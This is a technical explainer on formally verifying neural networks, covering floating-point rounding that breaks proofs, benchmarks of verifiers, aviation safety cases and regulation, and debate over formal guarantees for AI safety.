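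In another test, a network predicted 50 steps of a simple system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on held-out data. The verifier certified 97.2 per cent of the input set but still found 1,955 counterexamples where the error exceeded 0.1.

We don't have an exact F for a real machine to compare the model with. Measurements give the model's error only at particular states, so a proof also needs a limit on how fast the error can change, as it does when it uses samples of a network's output. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't certify an unknown system and leave finding ε to others. If the bound on the error holds only with 99 per cent confidence, the stability proof also holds only with that confidence.

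A larger ε also makes the condition harder to satisfy, and the published proofs cover only very small disturbances. The wind in the quadrotor example can accelerate the vehicle by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, about 0.03 per cent of gravity. The push on the robot arm is at most 0.025 newtons, roughly the weight of a small coin. These examples show that the verifier can account for a disturbance, but an engineer would need proofs for much larger ones before relying on them outdoors.

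## Does a proof about the network hold for the software that runs it?

A proof about a controller can fail because the engineer's model of the vehicle is wrong, or because the software doesn't compute the function that the verifier analysed. Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls the real-number function the theoretical network and the program on actual hardware the deployed network.

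### Rounding and the order of additions

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. The exact sum of 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ is 2, but the computed sum depends on the order of the additions:

| Order, from left to right | 32-bit result |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | 2 |
| 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 |
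| 1 + 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 |

In 32-bit floating point, the sum of 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ depends on the order of addition, because adding a single 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits and gives 2 in every order.

A neuron adds up many products, and the network's description doesn't specify the order of addition. *TAO* (2025) lists changes in that order, merged operations and scheduling among the reasons deployed networks give varying results.

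Rounding errors are usually tiny. In the running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [0.4, 0.6], 32-bit rounding changes the output by roughly 10⁻⁷ if the tanh routine is accurate, and the property f(x) ≤ 0.35 holds with a margin of almost 0.05. Large intermediate values can make the errors much bigger. Suppose another layer adds 4,194,304 to both neurons' outputs before the subtraction. The constants cancel in exact arithmetic, so the network still computes f. But 32-bit numbers of this size are ½ apart. At x = 0.5 the two sums round to 4,194,305 and 4,194,304.5, so the software returns 0.5 instead of 0.2995, which violates the property.

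### What outward rounding guarantees

The verifier also rounds its results. Interval methods can handle this with outward rounding, which always rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. For x in [0.4, 0.6], the upper end of tanh(x) is about 0.5370496. Ordinary rounding to four decimals gives 0.5370, so the interval excludes the true upper end. Outward rounding gives 0.5371, which keeps it inside.

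With outward rounding, the interval always contains the theoretical network's output, but it may not contain the deployed network's output. For example, no rounding occurs in the table's first order, so a verifier that uses it returns [2, 2]. A program that uses the third order returns 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier also used the third order, outward rounding would give [0, 4], which contains all three results.

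Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the program's exact order of operations and numerical precision. If the order can vary, the verifier needs an order that produces the smallest possible output for a safe lower bound and one that produces the largest for a safe upper bound. They suspect that finding such orders is NP-hard, and show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, can fail. Linear relaxation and zonotopes have the same problem.

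Interval bound propagation assumes that an activation never decreases, and rounding can also break this assumption. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always increases in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A verifier that evaluates only the two ends of an interval can miss this decrease.

### Tests with deceptive networks

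To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers that work normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. They ran the classifiers with two software libraries, on CPUs and GPUs, and with one or ten images at a time. In one setup, a network classified 98.11 per cent of the images correctly in batches of ten but 0.11 per cent one at a time.

They then gave these networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. The verifiers were β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, MN-BaB, MIPVerify, DeepPoly, its zonotope counterpart DeepZ, and two tools that refine the last two with integer programming. On 100 test images, a verifier passed only if it certified none of them:

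| What changes the network's behaviour | Did it happen in a tested environment? | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest test | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder test | yes | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest test | no | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder test to luck, because the theory doesn't guarantee them. The results show that a proof about the theoretical network gives no protection against a supplier trying to deceive the verifier, but not how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network.

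Researchers showed in 2021 that numerical errors can invalidate a verified result. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network, while Zombori and colleagues exploited errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. In 2025, three of the eight verifiers tested still gave wrong results on Zombori and colleagues' network.

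### Adding rounding errors to the bound

One solution is to bound the rounding error for all orders of addition at once. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for Lipschitz certificates. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, a sum of n products differs from its exact value by at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers near zero. For 32-bit numbers u = 2⁻²⁴, so γₙ is about 0.00005 for 784 inputs.

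A larger Lipschitz constant can't account for these errors, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the theoretical network's constant L and subtracts two error bounds. The deployed network provably keeps its label within distance ε of an input c if, for every rival label,

m(c) − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

Here m(c) is the computed lead of the chosen label over its rival at input c. E_centre bounds the rounding error in that lead at c, and E_ball bounds it at every input within distance ε of c. Both bounds come from a layer-by-layer calculation that amplifies the error from earlier layers and adds each layer's own rounding error. The calculation also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

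On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found counterexamples to real-number certificates only at radii of roughly 4 · 10⁻⁸ to 2 · 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary images found none. When Murray added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, the digit classifier still had 98.33 per cent accuracy, but the search found counterexamples to 24 of its 9,549 certificates. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, it found counterexamples to 370, or 7.9 per cent. The new method rejected all of these certificates.

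The cost is that fewer inputs can be certified. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic, and the last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run to tighten the error bounds:

| Task | Real-number certificate | With rounding errors | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing images | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
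| Particle physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

With 16-bit numbers, the method certifies nothing. It also excludes tanh and sigmoid, because their implementations add their own rounding errors. Verifying smooth controllers, for which Taylor bounds are most useful, would require at least a proven error bound for the activation routine.

Any output bound can be adjusted for rounding if the rounding error is also bounded. If the theoretical output never exceeds U and rounding changes it by at most E, the deployed output never exceeds U + E. In a stability proof, the effect of rounding on the control can count as part of the disturbance.

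### Norms and derivatives

A verifier can also get a derivative bound wrong for the theoretical network if it underestimates a matrix norm. Power iteration, a common way to compute the Euclidean norm of a matrix M, repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result. M cannot stretch any vector by a factor greater than the norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below.

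Gram iteration approaches it from above. Each step replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, which squares the norm. The method then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the norm, and undoes the squaring by taking further roots. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, whose norm is 3, the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
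|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Power iteration started from (0, 1) would return 2 however many steps it ran. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns that stopping power iteration early inflates the certified radius.

The error matters more for higher derivatives, whose bounds contain squares or cubes of these norms. A norm that is 1 per cent too low makes a cubed term about 3 per cent too low. HITAB also needs the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the centre of each box. One could bound it from above by adding s times the identity matrix, with s large enough to make every eigenvalue positive, then applying Gram iteration and subtracting s from the result.

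Gram iteration must also account for rounding errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute with exact fractions, which takes tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Murray's later method uses 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the accumulated error. It takes 19.5 seconds on the same classifier and gives almost identical norms.

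The gradient method of Zhou and colleagues rounds outward and lets the user choose how many digits the intervals keep. They compared their program with three others that implement sound methods in ordinary floating point. On a tiny ReLU network and a very small box around a kink, the three others all returned Lipschitz constants that were too low. The errors became less significant as the box grew.

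The running time of Zhou and colleagues' program grows almost linearly with the network's depth and width. But each split halves every side of the input box and produces 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs, so splitting is practical only for networks with up to about ten inputs. They had to analyse a digit classifier with 784 inputs without splitting.

A correct derivative bound describes only the theoretical network. The deployed network's output changes in tiny steps, so its derivative is zero or undefined. The previous section proved that the running example rises on [0.4, 0.5] with a slope of at least 0.047. Neighbouring 32-bit inputs there are about 3 · 10⁻⁸ apart, so the proof guarantees a rise of only 1.4 · 10⁻⁹ between them, which is less than the gap between neighbouring outputs. The software's output may therefore stay the same or fall. If rounding changes each output by at most 10⁻⁷, the proof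 guarantees a higher output only when the inputs are more than about 4.3 · 10⁻⁶ apart.

### Verifying the code itself

General software verifiers can analyse the network's C code, including its rounding and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half the programs violate their stated property. The team established whether most programs satisfy their property by construction, exhaustive testing or counterexamples, but for some networks they had to trust proofs from verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic.

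Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. A false alarm reports a violation that doesn't exist, and a false proof misses one that does:

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

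On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the problems correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly. They solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers but only 3 per cent of those about reinforcement learning controllers with two hidden layers. Many programs call mathematical functions that the tools don't fully support. Supplying code for these functions removed most of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms, but gave the tools more code to analyse.

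All of the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they tested an unmodified version. Earlier versions gave hundreds of wrong verdicts because of a programming error that went unnoticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2025 version gave 231 correct and 10 incorrect answers. The 2026 version gave no incorrect answers, but only 114 correct ones.

### Checking the verifier's work

Users don't have to trust all of a verifier's code if it also outputs a certificate, which is evidence that a small independent program can check. Checking a proof is often easy, even though finding it may take a long search. LipSDP's certificate for the two-neuron network is the pair of multipliers 2 and 4, and anyone can check the resulting identity by multiplying it out. When β-CROWN finds that a case is empty, the certificate is the set of multipliers that exposes the contradiction.

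A certificate for a whole branch-and-bound search would list the final subproblems and the multipliers used in each. The checker would confirm that the subproblems cover every allowed input and recompute each bound with exact fractions. The check wouldn't depend on how the search chose its splits. The list could be long, since β-CROWN examined about 200,000 subproblems per property on one CIFAR-10 network. The certificate would also apply only to the theoretical network unless its inequalities accounted for the software's rounding errors.

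A program that checks a verifier's evidence has to be more reliable than the verifier. Software verification competitions already require evidence for verdicts, but Manino and colleagues point out that the programs that check that evidence are specialised software verifiers and can also be wrong.

Another approach is to prove the verifier's code correct once. Tobler and colleagues did this for a Lipschitz certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks programs against their specifications. They had found serious flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. For a digit classifier with manipulated weights, the earlier certifier reported correct and robust classifications on 98.42 per cent of 10,000 images, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. It also certified any input for which all the scores were equal. The verified certifier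 excludes these errors and is almost as precise. On another digit classifier, it certified 95.74 per cent of the images, compared with 95.76 per cent for the earlier program.

Murray proved the theorems about rounding in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, with help from AI systems including Claude Code. Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but a person still has to confirm that the definitions and assumptions match the real problem. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without such a proof. Murray tested it against the verified certifier on three classifiers, and its real-number results matched exactly.

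## What can a proven output bound contribute to a safety case?

Even a bound that holds for the deployed software covers only part of the argument that an aircraft or a car is safe. The whole argument, called a safety case, uses evidence to support the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides that claim into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or a proof can support each of them.

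### One claim about collision avoidance

Suppose a drone carries a collision-avoidance network like those of ACAS Xu, and its maker claims that when an intruder approaches from the left at close range, the drone avoids it by turning right. An output bound can prove that the network advises a right turn for every input in a box X. The claim also depends on several other steps:

| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | Does an output bound help? |
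|---|---|---|
| A right turn avoids the collision in these encounters | flight model, simulation, reachable sets | partly, by limiting the control in each period |
| The network advises a right turn for every input in X | output bounds on differences between scores | yes |
| The onboard software gives the same advice | code verification, tests | yes, if the bound includes rounding errors |
| The sensors report an input in X whenever such an encounter occurs | sensor trials, failure records | no |
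| The drone completes the turn in time | flight tests | no |
| Encounters outside X are also safe | further proofs, a backup system | only with a bound for each further region |

Sensor error affects how large X has to be. If the property should hold for true distances between 2,000 and 4,000 feet, and the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 100 feet, the proof has to cover reported distances from 1,900 to 4,100 feet. The larger box makes the bound looser. If the sensor error exceeds 100 feet in one encounter out of 100,000, the proof doesn't apply to that encounter. Without other evidence about such cases, the maker can't claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, however tight the bound is.

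The property may also be the wrong one. It can be too strict, as φ2 was for the ACAS Xu networks. Nearly all of them violated it, yet engineers accepted their behaviour. A property that is too weak is more dangerous. A network can provably advise a right turn throughout X and still cause a collision if X starts at a distance where turning is already too late.

A bound is most useful where testing would take too long. If n independent tests all succeed, we can be 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about 4.6/n. The earlier certification work on ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none failed and they were as varied as real ones, this limit would be about 3 in a million. Rules for large passenger aircraft typically require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 4.6 billion hours without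 a failure, or more than 500,000 years. If a proof rules out wrong advice inside X, testing no longer has to account for it, but must still account for the sensor failures.

### What aviation authorities ask for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. It lists objectives that an applicant for approval should meet and suggests possible ways to meet many of them, called "anticipated means of compliance". Several objectives concern matters that output bounds can address.

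The applicant should verify that the trained network is stable when its inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise. This check should cover the whole operational design domain, which is all the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. Another objective is robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs that are outside the domain or that an attacker might choose. The applicant should also set a tolerance for differences between the outputs of the trained network and those of the installed version, and a bound on rounding errors would be useful for this.

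EASA expects formal methods to be a promising means of compliance for robustness, but finds that they currently appear to be "limited to local evaluations". That is a fair description for image classifiers, where a typical proof covers a small region around one picture. It is too pessimistic for a network with five inputs, because a verifier can split the entire domain into boxes and check them all. EASA also suggests a more modest use than proof, in which a solver searches for adversarial inputs and the developer adds them to the training data.

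EASA has also tried formal methods with an aircraft supplier, Collins Aerospace. *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied them to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, so that ground crews can plan maintenance. The project concluded that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. It did not recommend any particular method.

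Collins contributed a benchmark of the same kind to VNN-COMP, with three networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that its robustness properties let 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent. Other properties require the estimate to be monotone near a given point, or to stay in an expected range when the inputs stay in theirs. According to EASA, collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu was one of three use cases in a second research project, MLEAP.

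The verifier itself may also need approval. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, EASA proposes that the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Qualification is the formal process of showing that a tool is fit for its task. Applied to neural network verifiers, this rule would favour those that produce certificates, because a small program that checks certificates is easier to qualify than a large one that runs on graphics processors.

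### Recommended, proposed and required

None of this guidance obliges a manufacturer to prove an output bound. The 2024 concept paper describes what applicants should show and leaves the method open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. It also identifies the difficulty of translating the aircraft's operating conditions into a domain for the network and keeping a traceable link between the two. A developer has to do this before any proof, so someone has to justify the input box given to the verifier.

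The next documents are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The requirements are technology-independent, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, so they seem unlikely to prescribe a particular kind of bound. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

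Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. The two organisations formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first product, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed how machine learning fits existing standards and what a new standard would need. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the new standard in June 2026, but the web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on gaps in the treatment of reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

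*Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026), the abstract of a DATE keynote on the draft, predicts that formal methods will play a large role in safety assurance. One speaker's prediction is weak evidence of what the final text will require. Even after an industry standard is published, applicants normally can't use it to gain approval until an authority accepts it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still reports uncertainty about how to certify machine learning confidently for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

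Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A draft technical specification, ISO/IEC 42119-3, presents formal verification more broadly as a way to prove properties of AI systems, especially in safety-critical applications. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

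### Images and language lack an exact unsafe set

An engineer can write down which inputs to the collision-avoidance network require a right turn, because those inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera network receives pixels, and a stop sign has no definition in terms of pixels. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's *When to Trust AI* gives examples of how hard traffic signs are to specify. Changing a single pixel made one network classify a red traffic light as green, and modern cars have misread physically altered signs.

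Verifiers usually replace the missing definition with local robustness, which requires the label to stay correct if each pixel of a known image changes by at most ε. This property is exact, but it covers few of the changes that matter on a road. If a camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, a pixel on the edge of a white sign can change from almost black to almost white, which is far more than the 1/255 or 8/255 that typical proofs allow. Snow and fog also change many pixels by large amounts.

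A generative network can help with this problem. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains a network that generates a picture of the road from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the verifier treats both networks as one with five inputs and proves that the estimated distance stays close to the input distance. The property now concerns a physical quantity, and the input box has five dimensions instead of thousands. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, so the safety case needs separate evidence that these resemble real camera images.

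In language, the inputs are words, which don't vary continuously. A verifier can let the vector that represents a word vary within a small ball, but most vectors in the ball correspond to no word. Even a one-word change, such as inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The output property is even harder to specify, because "the answer contains no dangerous advice" has no formula J(x) whose maximum a verifier could bound. A second network could be trained to score the danger, and a verifier could prove that the score stays low, but this would show that the answers are safe only if the second network scores them correctly.

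### How large are the networks in current proofs?

The largest network in the 2025 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Its properties cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark includes the hardest of these properties, but that doesn't mean any tool proved them. The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because the networks in the road-picture benchmark have up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs.

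Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are much smaller in the competition. The two models in the 2025 vision transformer benchmark have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's developers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The models classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The competition's sentence classifiers, which aren't transformers, have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

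By comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Companies generally don't publish the sizes of leading closed models.

Size is only part of the difficulty. A transformer's attention layers compute weighted averages of their inputs, and the weights depend on products of those same inputs. A small case shows what this does to derivatives. Take two inputs a and c, each a single number, and let the layer's output for the first be

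(a·e^(a·a) + c·e^(a·c)) / (e^(a·a) + e^(a·c)).

At a = 0 both weights are ½, and the slope of the output with respect to a is ½ + c²/4. For c = 2 the slope is 1.5, and for c = 100 it is about 2,500. Since c can be any number, no global Lipschitz constant exists. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this for standard attention in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) and proposed a variant that has a global constant. Standard attention still has a local constant on any bounded box, but it can be large, and each additional layer multiplies it.

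*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a different kind of proof. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on their accuracy over all possible inputs. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Shorter proofs used knowledge of how the network solves the task and generally gave weaker limits. One obstacle was that small errors with no recognisable structure add up, as error intervals do in Taylor models. The task has an exact definition, unlike most uses of language models.

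### Safety levels between safe and unsafe

A single yes-or-no property can be too strict. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) arranges the possible outputs in a hierarchy. In its example, a robot reads traffic signs, and for a partly covered sign the score for "stop" lies in [1, 3] and the score for "yield" in [2, 4]. These intervals overlap, so they don't determine which label wins. But "yield" always scores at least 2, so if the upper bounds for all ordinary signs, such as speed limits, are below 2, the highest-scoring label is always "stop" or "yield". The verifier can then report that the network always recognises a safety-critical sign, even if it may confuse the two.

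Marzari and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard, although the verifier may need fewer splits because it can accept a weaker answer early. The hierarchy also lets them rank attacks by how serious the resulting mistake is. But whether a mistake is tolerable depends on the rest of the system. For example, confusing "stop" with "yield" is harmless if the robot stops at both, but dangerous if it drives through a yield sign whenever it sees no traffic. An analyst has to justify the hierarchy in the safety case, like any other property.

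Another option is to measure how much of the input box is safe, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call quantitative verification. In the running example, one pass of linear relaxation proved f(x) ≤ 0.305 for x from 0.4 to 0.535, which is 67.5 per cent of the box, so at least that much of the box is safe. This share isn't a probability unless all inputs in the box are equally likely, and a drone may spend most of its time in the remaining 32.5 per cent.

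### Guarantees with a probability

Statistical guarantees replace "for every input" with "for most inputs drawn from this source". EASA asks applicants for generalisation bounds, which limit the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate in operation. One classical bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

√((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N),

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how complex the functions are that the network's architecture can represent. For d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.23. The error rate in operation could then be 23 percentage points higher than in training. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples. The agency acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead, since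 the resulting bound doesn't depend on the network's complexity.

With a million independent test examples, a standard inequality limits the difference between the measured and the true error rate to about 0.15 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence. That is good enough for many products but far too wide a margin to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion. The limit also applies only if the inputs in operation resemble the test data, and an attacker, a new type of aircraft or unusual weather can break this condition. An output bound does not depend on it, because the bound holds for every input in the box, however rare.

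The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. An output bound shows that the network's advice is right throughout X, and statistics from sensor trials give an upper limit on how often the input lies outside X. If the proof is sound, the probability of wrong advice is at most the probability that the input lies outside X. Combining them requires far fewer assumptions about which inputs inside X are common, but it still requires data on the rare inputs outside X.

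### Can AI safety rest on formal guarantees?

Some researchers want guarantees like these to cover much more capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a general scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

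The stability proofs for small controllers already fit this pattern. The equation ẋ = F(x, u) is the world model, the decrease condition for the Lyapunov function is part of the specification, and branch and bound with derivative bounds is the verifier. Bounding derivatives is thus a concrete way to provide a verifier for a drone. Nothing comparable exists for a trillion-parameter network, and standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, which suggests that the same bounds won't simply scale up.

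The verifier can instead check something smaller that the large network produces. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that powerful AI systems should write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a human specification. People would then need to trust only the proof checker and the specification. For instance, a language model could design a controller with 30 neurons, and an ordinary verifier could prove that the controller keeps a drone stable. This avoids the problem of scale when the result is a small program or controller, but not when it is the model's own conversation with a user, because then there is no smaller object to verify.

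The critics' main objection concerns the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can't be better than the model and measurements behind it. Proving that an AI system won't help create a dangerous pathogen, for example, would require a model of human biology far more accurate than any that exists. He also points out that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine matches that design, so someone would have to inspect the machine.

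Dalrymple and colleagues already allow for part of this. They want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, so the guarantee is explicitly relative to the model. Aircraft engineers also work with imperfect models and add margins, such as the disturbance limit ε in a stability proof.

The reply is convincing where someone can measure ε. A drone maker can fly the drone in strong wind, record how far its motion departs from the equations, and repeat the proof with a larger disturbance. For pathogens or for the effects of advice on millions of users, nobody knows how to measure such a limit, or even which variables the model should contain. Even for drones, there is little evidence so far, since the published stability proofs allow for only tiny disturbances.
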